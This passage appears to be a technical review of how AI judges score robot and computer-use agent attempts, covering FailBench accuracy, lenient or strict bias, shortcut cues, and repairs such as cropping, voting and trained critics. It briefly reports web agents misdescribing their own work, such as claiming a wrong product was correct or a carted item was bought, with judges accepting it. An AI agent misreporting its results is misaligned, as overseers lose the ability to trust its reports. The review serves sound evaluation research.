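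The labels come from the people who originally collected the attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any that had a wrong or ambiguous label. This makes the labels more trustworthy but also removes some of the attempts a judge would find hardest.

They describe 75% of the failures as naturally occurring, but their counts for each source give 848 out of 1,176, or 72%. The 75% figure matches the share of all attempts that come from the eight sources of these failures. People staged another 168 failures, and 100 came from editing or relabelling after the recording. The origin of the last 60 is undocumented.

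### Accuracy from source to source

The 13 judges include six general-purpose models, two trained for general robot work, and five trained to detect robot failures. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. The mean weights 13 sources equally and excludes the fourteenth, which contains only failures. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, came second with 0.75, but led Gemini 3 Flash by 0.76 to 0.74 when the researchers pooled all the attempts. None of the five judges trained to detect failures scored above 0.63.

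| Source | What the recordings show | Failures | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it | Mean of 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Six tasks with a real arm | Staged | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moving items between bins | Natural | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RoboReward | Clips from many robots | Constructed afterwards | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| UR5-Fail | Picking, placing and pushing | Natural | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
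| Robometer | Robots at three universities | Undocumented | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Robometer, simulated | Simulated manipulation | Natural | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| BridgeData V2, edited | Household scenes | Constructed afterwards | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| RoboArena | Many policies on one type of robot | Natural | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| SimplerEnv | Simulated manipulation | Natural | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
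| ArmnetBench | Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | Natural | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| BotFails | Kitchen-style tasks | Staged | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| RH20T | A wide range of skills, seven robot set-ups | Natural | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembly on a standard task board | Natural | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Scores approach the maximum on RoboFAC, where Gemma reached 0.95. On REASSEMBLE, in which a person steers a robot arm by remote control to fit small parts together and take them apart, no judge scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence a verdict requires. Judges do well when they can see which object moved and where it went, but perform close to chance when success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated.

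The scores are better supported than this explanation. The researchers didn't label each attempt by the kind of evidence it required. They based the contrast on a small share of the errors, which they read by hand without a fixed protocol, and they state that it has no statistical support. RoboFAC only partly fits this contrast, since a third of its failures are grasping errors, which also involve contact. The assembly attempts may be hard for other reasons, including the size of the parts and the specialised knowledge the board requires.

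The ceiling of 0.60 is also approximate. REASSEMBLE contributes only 124 attempts, so chance could move a score by up to nine points in either direction. In a second run, with settings that reduced randomness, Gemma scored 0.61 on these attempts and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 0.57. On RoboArena, Gemma's score rose from 0.70 to 0.80 between the two runs. A gap of a few points on a single source is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

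### What the judges wrote before answering

Most of the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues read came from Gemma, because it writes out its reasoning. It often identified the doubtful point but still answered "success". For one toy left at the mouth of a drawer, it wrote, "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but never answered the question. On a failed stacking attempt, it concluded that there was no reason to believe the attempt had failed.

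Some of the reasoning contradicted the images. In one recording, an apple fell from the gripper on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, one camera angle made some grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws, while two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success". It also judged a bolt to be inserted although the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

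These examples suggest that the judges tend to report success when the evidence is unclear, but nobody counted how often this happened. The collection that contains only failures, 30 scripted ones, allows a small check. In the first run, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 40% of them and Gemma rejected 73%. In the second, they rejected 57% and 63%. The difference between the two judges is therefore uncertain, but both accepted a sizeable share of the failures in each run.

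Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one. The researchers take this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't correct the bias towards judging attempts successful. The difference in length can't establish that, because a difficult attempt could cause both longer reasoning and more errors. A better test would give the judge the same attempts with different amounts of reasoning. Sun and colleagues did this with computer-use judges, and the weakest judge gained a few points while the strongest gained almost nothing.

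### Natural, staged and edited failures

If judges recognise traces of construction, they should do better on constructed failures than on natural ones. Averaging the scores by origin gives weak support for this:

| Judge | Natural (8 sources) | Staged (2 sources) | Constructed after recording (2 sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
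| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

All four judges scored higher on staged failures than on natural ones. Failures constructed after the recording were clearly easier only for Gemini and Gemma. But Gemini's scores on the natural sources alone range from 0.60 to 0.89, a much larger spread than the gaps between types of failure. Two of the types also include only two sources each.

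The sources differ in almost everything else. The edited BridgeData recordings consist of the first and last frames from one camera, while ArmnetBench has video from three cameras. A person steers the robot in some collections, and a policy controls it in others. The assembly recordings, which were hard for every judge, are all in the natural group.

The meaning of "failure" varies between datasets. BotFails counts an attempt as a failure if its collectors marked any frame as abnormal. An attempt in which the robot fumbles, recovers and finishes the job can therefore be labelled a failure, and a judge that correctly reports that the job was finished is marked wrong. RH20T's operators rated attempts from 0 to 9, and any rating of 2 or higher counts as a success, so some successes may look poor.

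The specialised judge Guardian scored 0.85 on the edited BridgeData recordings, the best result of any judge on that source, and between 0.50 and 0.74 on the other twelve sources. Guardian's developers made those edited failures, so the judge may have learned to recognise traces of the editing, but it may equally have learned what BridgeData's kitchens and camera angles look like. To tell these explanations apart, a laboratory would have to collect natural, staged and edited failures of the same task, with the same robot and cameras, and label them by one rule.

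### Higher scores on one robot platform

Chen reports much higher figures in the October 2026 evaluation of RoboJev and newer general-purpose models. The evaluation uses three test sets: 268 attempts with the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm; 459 attempts from laboratories and robots not included in RoboJev's robot training; and 135 videos shared by members of the public. The first two columns below give balanced accuracy, and the last gives plain accuracy.

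| Judge | SO-101 | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | Community videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |

GPT-6 Astra received only four frames of each attempt, taken at the start, one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. It scored 93.3% on the SO-101 and 77.8% on the second set. The model and the number of frames were the same, so the 15.5-point difference comes from the recordings and their labels.

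These figures may be better than FailBench's because the failures were easier to detect, not because the models are newer. The SO-101 attempts come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's sources, and there Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. But Navasardyan and colleagues used only attempts by π0.5, the most successful policy in that collection, while Chen's set covers seven policies. Weak policies probably fail more often in obvious ways, such as never reaching the object. This would fit the finding by Guan and colleagues that training can leave a robot with failures that are harder to detect.

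A second comparison instead favours the older model. Chen's 459 attempts probably come from the same collection as FailBench's Robometer recordings. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on the FailBench recordings, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 0.78 on Chen's set. But Navasardyan and colleagues kept only 120 attempts, after reviewing the candidates by hand and excluding clips of partial progress and one robot set-up with a moving camera. Neither comparison shows how much judges have improved, because the models were not tested on a shared set of recordings.

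How unclear cases are handled matters as much as which robot is used. Chen started with 200 community videos and left out the 65 unclear ones. GPT-6 Astra was right on 125 of the other 135, which gives the 92.6% in the table. But each of the 65 excluded attempts either succeeded or failed, and a judge in ordinary use would have to give a verdict on it. If half of those verdicts were right, accuracy on all 200 videos would be about 79%. Chen therefore doesn't apply the 92.6% figure to the full set.

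FailBench similarly omits ArmnetBench attempts that the operator called suboptimal and RoboReward clips scored four out of five, which means nearly complete. People would disagree most about these attempts, so both evaluations probably overstate how well judges would do on everything a robot records.

### Web and computer agents

For web agents, the usual starting point is *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), in which experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five sets of web tasks. All 12 judges tested had precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures.

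Many of the errors involved an agent that described its own work incorrectly. One agent had to open the second product in the second row of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another case, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped, and the judge reported a purchase.

Lù and colleagues also removed the judge's view of the web page. A judge built on GPT-4o mini had 64.5% precision when it saw the final screenshot, and 60.7% when it had only the agent's actions and reasoning, with neither the screenshot nor a text description of the page. It recognised 78% of the successes with the screenshot and 74% with only the actions and reasoning. Most of its agreement with the experts therefore didn't depend on seeing the page. As with the similar test in *OSReward*, this doesn't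 prove that the judge used a shortcut.

Precision is hard to compare across benchmarks because it depends on how often the agents succeed. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as a simple judge on two sets of desktop tasks. The judge accepted 28% of the failures on OSWorld, a set of general computer tasks, and 25% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. Its precision was 68% on OSWorld but 43% on ScienceBoard. These rates imply that agents had succeeded in about 44% of the OSWorld attempts and 24% of the ScienceBoard ones. When fewer attempts succeed, a judge that accepts failures at a similar rate ends up with a larger share of failures among the attempts it accepts.

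Some of these errors occur because the decisive evidence is in a file that the judge never receives, rather than because the judge misreads the images. An edited document can look the same on screen whether or not the agent saved it, and an operation can fail without a visible warning.

The largest 2026 comparison, *OSReward*, suggests that judges have improved but still struggle with unclear cases. Across all 1,019 trajectories, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time. On the hard set it scored 69.7%, but most of those trajectories had divided the human annotators too. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

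Human labels for web tasks can be unstable. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, re-examined 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had called successful and considered eight of them failures. In their own data, annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After reading an automatic judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to failures that the annotators had missed, though some annotators may have deferred to the judge.

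On other tasks, agreement is much better. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between a judge and human annotators on the final verdicts for 100 office-style tasks. The judge's remaining errors arose mostly when one window covered another and hid the result. But a judge's agreement with labels means little if the labels are unreliable. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which two models labelled 150 recorded trajectories and disagreed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of them. The auditors allowed the label "unclear" for cases that the recordings couldn't settle.

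### No common direction of error

In the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues read, and in most of those on web tasks, the vision-language judge accepted a failure. A study from robot software testing shows that this tendency depends on the judge and the task. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, with equal numbers of successes and failures for each task. Because of this balance, the rejection rates below can be calculated from the precision and recall that they report.

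| Task | GPT-4.1: successes accepted | GPT-4.1: failures rejected | Gemini 2.5 Flash: successes accepted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 25% | 95% | 73% | 43% |
| Pick up an object | 54% | 84% | 84% | 46% |
| Put an object into another | 74% | 98% | 65% | 82% |
| Put an object onto another | 75% | 97% | 87% | 58% |

GPT-4.1 was strict on every task, especially the first, where it rejected three quarters of the successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was lenient on three of the four tasks. Its typical mistakes included accepting attempts in which the robot had only nearly finished or had put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can. In a pilot test on 24 videos, four open models labeled every attempt a success.

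The models' confidence did not reveal these errors. On the first task, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 58% of the time, but it assigned its own answers an average probability above 99.9%. Saurabh and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty was only weakly related to the size of its errors.

The same model can also be too strict in one test and too lenient in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most successes in the grid worlds, but in *OSReward* it accepted 97.5% of successes and, on the hard set, more than half of the failures. The images, the agent's written account, the prompt or the mix of tasks may explain the difference, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

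Replacing the model inside a judge can also shift its errors from accepting failures to rejecting successes, so operators may need to change which verdicts they check. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing web judge, the share of failures it accepted fell from 45% to 10% on one of their sets, and the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

Two of FailBench's specialised judges labelled almost every attempt a failure. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced selection from the same source, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

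### What agreement with labels can establish

In none of these robot and computer-use evaluations did the testers hold the surface cues fixed while changing the outcome. A simple model shows how little the overall score then reveals about a judge's reasons. Suppose that a judge's verdict follows the decisive evidence in a share $e$ of attempts, and is right each time. In the rest, it follows something else and is right with probability $g$. Its agreement with correct labels is

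$$A = e + (1-e)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

With $A=0.77$, the judge relied on the evidence in 54% of attempts if its other verdicts were random guesses. That share falls to 23% if the other verdicts followed a surface cue that was right 70% of the time, and if the cue was right 77% of the time, the judge may never have used the evidence. Agreement therefore sets only an upper limit on how often the judge relied on the evidence.

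A low score is more informative. The near-chance results on assembly mean that the judges rarely used the decisive evidence to reach a correct verdict. They may have overlooked it, or the cameras may not have captured it. Mislabelled attempts would also lower the scores.

Selecting recordings carefully can also exclude particular cues. Navasardyan and colleagues balanced successes and failures within each task for ArmnetBench, SimplerEnv and Robometer. A judge that reads only the instruction would score about 0.50 on these sets, so Gemini 3 Flash's scores of 0.71 to 0.83 must come partly from the images. However, the judge may still be relying on visual cues other than evidence of whether the task succeeded. In PhAIL, where the same judge scored 0.89, 61 of the 67 failures are attempts that ran out of time. An item still in its first bin is good evidence of failure, but a judge might also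 have learned to associate unusually long videos with failure.

RoboArena comes closest to a matched test with real robots. FailBench takes one success and one failure from each of 50 RoboArena sessions, and the two attempts in a session share a scene. As with the matched starts described earlier, the robots' movements can still differ, but scoring by pair would reveal a judge that reacts only to the scene. Given its balanced accuracy of 0.72 on these attempts, Gemini 3 Flash could have judged both correctly in anywhere from 44% to 72% of the sessions. Scoring its existing verdicts by session would give the exact figure.

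## Attempts to make judges follow the evidence

Making a judge answer "failure" more often is the easiest way to stop it from accepting failures, but it then rejects more successes too and may be no better at telling the two apart. A real repair widens the gap between the share of successes the judge accepts and the share of failures it accepts. This gap is Youden's $J$, which equals acceptance of successes plus rejection of failures minus 1.

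Even $J$ can mislead when a judge starts out extremely strict or lenient. A judge that rejects everything has a $J$ of zero however well it reads the images, and a more moderate cut-off could raise the figure without any improvement in its reading. Signal detection theory, the study of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, has a measure that allows for this. Suppose the judge gives each rollout a hidden score and answers "success" above some cut-off, and that the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is

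$$d' = z(\text{acceptance}) - z(1-\text{rejection})$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. Moving the cut-off changes acceptance and rejection but leaves $d'$ the same. Guessing scores 0. Real judges' scores may not follow such neat curves, so small differences in $d'$ mean little.

### Asking for a different kind of answer

Zhang and colleagues gave two judges the same grid-world storyboards, each with a successful example, under three prompts. The judges had to give only a verdict under the direct prompt, a verdict in a structured format under the second, and a structured verdict with a rationale under the third. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

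| Judge | Prompt | Acceptance | Rejection | Paired discrimination | $J$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 82.7% | 54.1% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | Structured verdict | 70.4% | 52.0% | 26.5% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | Structured rationale | 44.9% | 87.8% | 39.8% | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct | 25.5% | 93.9% | 22.4% | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Structured verdict | 69.4% | 81.6% | 54.1% | 0.51 | 1.41 |
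| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Structured rationale | 52.0% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.32 | 0.88 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a rationale made it stricter, with no sign that it became better at telling successes from failures. The share of failures it wrongly accepted fell from 46% to 12%, but the share of true successes it accepted fell by 38 points. As a result, $J$ went down slightly, and $d'$ hardly changed. Checking only the failures would make the change look like an improvement.

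Paired discrimination rose by 3.1 points, but the interval for that change runs from −10.2 to +16.3. The rates fit a set of 98 pairs, so the counts can be inferred. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted both rollouts in 45 pairs, rejected both in 17 and got none backwards. With the rationale, it accepted both in 5, rejected both in 47 and got 7 backwards, though some of those 7 may include unreadable answers. Conditional discrimination rose from 44% to 89%, which shows again that this measure favors strict judges.

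The structured verdict affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 differently, raising its acceptance by 44 points and lowering its rejection by only 12. It got 53 pairs right instead of 22, and the intervals for the two rates don't overlap. If only its cut-off had shifted, it would have accepted far more failures. The one-word answer format may therefore have caused part of this judge's severity in the other tests.

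Adding a rationale then undid much of the gain, lowering paired discrimination by 17 points (interval 7 to 29). The prompt with a rationale still has a higher $J$ than the direct prompt, but almost the same $d'$, so the higher $J$ could be due to a more moderate cut-off.

It's unclear why a structured format helped one judge so much. The same format lowered GPT-5.4's paired discrimination by ten points, so a prompt that improves one judge may not improve another.

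### Cropping to the decisive region

If supplying simulator facts helps judges as much as it did in the grid worlds, making the decisive facts easier to see might help too. In a robot recording, only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace may show whether a peg is seated. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore tried cropping the picture in two steps.

First, a model called the localiser receives the instruction and four frames that span the attempt. It returns one rectangle around the region that should show whether the attempt succeeded. The program crops images from fixed cameras to that rectangle but doesn't crop images from moving cameras, such as one on the robot's wrist. A judge then gives its verdict with the same prompt, number of frames and settings as before.

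The localiser doesn't receive the success label, so it can't leak the label to the judge. But it can guess the outcome from the four frames, and its choice of rectangle may convey that guess. The judge therefore gets the benefit of a second look at the frames.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p = 0.0015). Mean balanced accuracy over the 13 sources with both outcomes rose from 0.773 to 0.797, or from about 0.55 to 0.59 in $J$. Balanced accuracy counts both false positives and false negatives, so simply trading one for the other wouldn't produce this rise.

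The gain is uneven, though. In SimplerEnv, one of the two simulated sources, cropping corrected 58 wrong verdicts and made 26 correct ones wrong, which accounts for about half of the net improvement. On the other 12 sources, it corrected 165 and made 134 wrong, and McNemar's formula gives 3.01, short of the 3.84 needed for significance. Leaving out the best source is a harsh test, but it shows how much the overall gain depends on SimplerEnv. Scores fell by 4.5 points on PhAIL's bin-to-bin recordings and by 4 points on the edited BridgeData ones. On the assembly recordings, they rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

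Navasardyan and colleagues also swapped the models to find out which step mattered:

| Localiser | Judge | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.797 |
| None | Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.768 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.787 |

Gemma did better with Gemini's rectangles than with its own, so the choice of region matters. The benefit also depends on the judge, since the rectangles that helped Gemini by almost 11 points in SimplerEnv did not help Gemma.

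The improvement doesn't seem to come from magnification. With Gemini as localiser and Gemma as judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle scored 0.784, almost the same as cropping, while enlarging the crop to the original frame size scored only 0.774. The improvement may come from removing distractions.

Cropping could therefore reduce a judge's reliance on shortcuts. A tight crop around the peg would remove most of the robot's arm, so a judge that had relied on the arm's position would have to use something else. But a crop can also remove evidence, such as a dropped ring lying at the edge of the table. Matched pairs in which the arm moves identically would show whether cropping makes the verdict depend on the ring, but the cropping experiment didn't include any.

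### Letting three judges vote

Combining several judges is a simpler idea. Navasardyan and colleagues found that their 13 judges often erred on different attempts, and that only 134 attempts were misjudged by all of the top three. But a majority vote of those three scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as the best one alone, which scored 0.76. On the assembly recordings, the vote scored 0.55.

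The reason is that the judges' errors overlapped more than they would by chance. To measure overlap, the researchers divided the number of attempts that two judges both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The overlap was 0.27 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma. If two judges each erred independently on a quarter of attempts, their overlap would be about 0.14.

A vote corrects a mistake only when the other two judges are right. If all three rely on the arm's position, they will agree, and their agreement will make a wrong verdict look more trustworthy.

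### Training a critic on matched starts

Sudhakar and colleagues changed the model itself, which prompting, cropping and voting don't do. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose which of two images shows more progress on a task, and they call the trained model a critic. Because the critic has to choose one image, it can't improve its score by becoming stricter or more lenient.

The training data consisted of two kinds of comparison. The first pairs two frames from the same successful attempt, 4 to 16 time steps apart, and labels the later one as showing more progress. The second uses the matched starts described earlier. It pairs frames from a success and a failure at the same time step and labels the success's frame as better.

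On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the critic chose correctly 93.6% of the time. Gemini 3 scored 54.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and ROVER, the best earlier method for estimating progress, scored 72.1%. The critic scored 91.4% on objects absent from its training and averaged 90.0% on eight tasks from a mostly real-world collection of recordings.

The gains are large, but the roughly 5,000 simulated test comparisons come from seven successes and seven failures, so they are far from independent. Matched starts also leave some surface cues, such as the arm's posture.

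Training on failures was important. A version trained only on successes scored almost as well overall (88.6%), but its accuracy dropped by 26% on comparisons between a success and a failure. Most of the other comparisons only require the model to recognise that a task has moved forward.

Sudhakar and colleagues then used the critic to guide a robot. At each planning step, the robot's policy proposes 100 possible action sequences, and the program keeps five that differ widely from one another. A video model predicts the final image for each. The critic compares all ten pairs of predicted images, and the robot carries out the sequence that wins the most comparisons.

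| Real-robot task | Policy alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Pick up a Lego block | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Put a Lego block in a bowl | 6 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The average gain is 11 percentage points. All three tasks improved, but none of the gains is statistically significant on its own if the trials are treated as independent. On a fourth task, pushing a bowl onto a mat, the overlap between the bowl and its target rose from 0.14 to 0.32. The critic trained only on successes brought almost no benefit on the two Lego tasks, with 12 and 6 successes out of 50.

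In simulation, average success over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. It rose on 12 tasks, including turning on an electric kettle (from 35% to 62%), but fell on five, four of which were pick-and-place tasks. For example, success at moving an object from the sink to the counter fell from 89% to 76%.

The simulator rendered the candidate outcomes in this test, so faulty video predictions can't explain the losses. The critic may have preferred the wrong images. The rule that keeps five very different action sequences may also have discarded the ordinary, reliable ones, leaving even a perfect critic with poor options. The policy results therefore measure the whole system, not just the critic.

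### New instructions for the same video

*RoboReward* trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). Its constructed failures, described earlier, are successful videos paired with counterfactual instructions that the robot had not fulfilled, and shortened versions of the same videos. A video looks the same under its original and counterfactual instructions, so the model has to use the wording to score both correctly.

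Removing parts of the smaller model's training data shows how much these constructed failures contributed. The figures are mean absolute errors, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model, Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Ordinary recordings | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Ordinary recordings and new instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
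| Ordinary recordings, new instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on constructed failures made a large difference on the benchmark as a whole but none on RoboArena, the part where the failures happened during ordinary attempts. The failures in the rest of the benchmark come from the same construction process as the training examples. The model may have learned to compare the instruction with the video, as intended, or it may partly have learned to recognize failures made by this process.

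Training on ordinary recordings alone made the model worse than its base across the whole benchmark. The model seems to have learned a shortcut. Apart from RoboArena, all the ordinary training recordings were successes with a score of 5, so a model could learn to give high scores to anything that resembled those collections. *RoboReward* attributes the poor result to the narrow range of failures in RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform, and both explanations could be right.

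Mean absolute error doesn't meet the standard set at the start of this section, because it can fall when a model that was too generous merely becomes harsher. The robot experiments are more persuasive. A robot arm trained on two unfamiliar tasks using rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model, from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 or from a person. Each resulting policy had 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
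|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's scores were clearly good enough to learn from, at least on these tasks. But the experiment included no policy trained on rewards from Qwen3-VL 8B, the model RoboReward 8B was made from, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from the special training.

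### Specialised judges and their base models

Navasardyan and colleagues made that kind of comparison for verdicts. They tested five judges trained to detect robot failures against the general-purpose models they were built from, using the same prompts, settings and images. All five specialists had lower mean balanced accuracy than their base models.

| Specialised judge | Specialist | Base model |
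|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian's near tie depends on the two sources that its developers created, where it beat its base model by 0.74 to 0.58 and by 0.85 to 0.56. On the other 11 sources, it averaged 0.596 and the base model 0.639. Training had improved Guardian on recordings like those it had learned from and made it worse on others.

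RoboReward's deficit is harder to interpret. It accepted all 30 attempts in the source that contains only failures, which suggests that it was lenient on at least some unfamiliar recordings. A model that gives scores from 1 to 5 may rank attempts well and still do badly if the cut-off for "success" is wrong. A ranking measure such as AUROC would distinguish poor ranking from a wrong cut-off, but the comparison used only balanced accuracy. On RoboArena, where RoboReward had trained on other recordings from the same collection, it scored 0.69 and its base model scored 0.68.

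### A gain on one robot

Chen compared RoboJev with its base model, JEV-27B-VL, on identical images and instructions, and reported both balanced accuracy and AUROC.

| Test set | Measure | RoboJev | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm | Balanced accuracy | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| SO-101 arm | AUROC | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | Balanced accuracy | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | AUROC | 0.890 | 0.900 |

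Balanced accuracy rose by 7.1 points (interval 3.0 to 11.5) on the SO-101, a type of robot that appears in the training data. There was no gain on unfamiliar laboratories and robots, where the small drop in AUROC could be due to chance.

A better cut-off probably explains much of the SO-101 gain. The base model already ranked successes above failures 97.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost the same AUROC on these attempts, 0.980, but a higher balanced accuracy, 92.5%. The base model might have gained several points from a different cut-off alone, which a team could set from a few dozen labelled attempts. The ranking also improved, with the share of wrongly ordered success-failure pairs falling from 2.1% to 0.7%.

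Most of the improvement also came from tasks that were in the robot-specific training data. Two of the SO-101 tasks were not, and on their 80 attempts RoboJev scored 92.5% and the base model 91.25%, a difference of one verdict.

Chen had tried to protect the model's performance on unfamiliar recordings. For each training example, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

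Here $y$ is the label, $q$ is the new model's pair of probabilities for "true" and "false", and $q_0$ is the base model's pair. The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the label a low probability, and the second is large when the model's answer moves away from the base model's. The weight $w$ balances the kinds of example, and $a$ is 1 for research collections and 0 for community videos and the SO-101 recordings. A version without the second term had an AUROC of 0.847 on the unfamiliar recordings, compared with 0.890 for the released model. Chen ran each version once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result fits the losses that Navasardyan and colleagues found in other specialists.

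The labels could also pass shortcuts on to RoboJev. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 10,216 of the 52,598 training attempts, and Chen kept a model-labeled attempt only if the two confidently agreed. Claude Opus 5.5 could veto a label when its own verdict was available. As Chen notes, this filter can't remove errors that the models share. If they all treat a withdrawn arm as a sign of success, RoboJev learns to do the same.

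### Training for stable scores

The repairs so far aim to make verdicts more accurate, but training can also target stability directly. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models that score text to give a text and its paraphrases similar scores. This also made the models more robust to other kinds of change, and on one difficult set of conversations it roughly halved the loss of performance that the changes caused.

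That study used no images, so it only suggests an approach for judges of robot videos. A robot judge trained this way would also need examples in which new wording changes the task, such as *RoboReward*'s counterfactual instructions. Otherwise it could learn to give stable judgments by ignoring the instruction.

### Which repairs have had a second test

A repair could raise accuracy on ordinary recordings by making the judge rely more on a useful shortcut. Ruling this out requires both matched pairs and presentation changes, but the studies described here rarely used either.

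| Repair | Matched pairs with the same actions | Presentation changes | Ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | 98 grid-world pairs | None reported | None reported |
| Cropping | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Three-judge vote | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Critic trained on matched starts | Only the starts match | None reported | Yes |
| *RoboReward*'s training | Same video, different instructions | None reported | Yes |
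| RoboJev's training | None reported | Rewording not checked | Yes |

The prompt format is the only repair in the table that has been tested on pairs that share every action, but it has no reported test on real recordings. The other repairs have been tested on real recordings. Chen states that RoboJev's sensitivity to rephrased instructions is unknown. This is a serious gap, because Jeung and colleagues found that rewording alone can flip a reward model's verdict on the same robot behaviour.

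### A minimal retest

A team that wants to adopt a judge, or a fix for one, could run a useful test in a few days. The old and new versions should judge the same material.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Write down the model version, prompt, number of frames, image layout and cut-off. A change in any of these makes a new judge.

2. **Collect ordinary attempts.** Take about 100 successes and 100 failures from the team's own robot, including near misses. Two people label each attempt without seeing the judge's verdict, and attempts that they can't settle form a separate group. Half of the labelled attempts serve to set the cut-off and the other half to test it.

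3. **Build about 100 matched pairs.** In a simulator, move the target to another visible place and replay the same actions. With a real robot arm, the team can record the motor commands of a successful ring attempt, shift the peg a few centimetres and send the same commands again. The arm then moves in nearly the same way, but the ring misses. The target should appear in both places equally often among the successes, so that its position gives nothing away.

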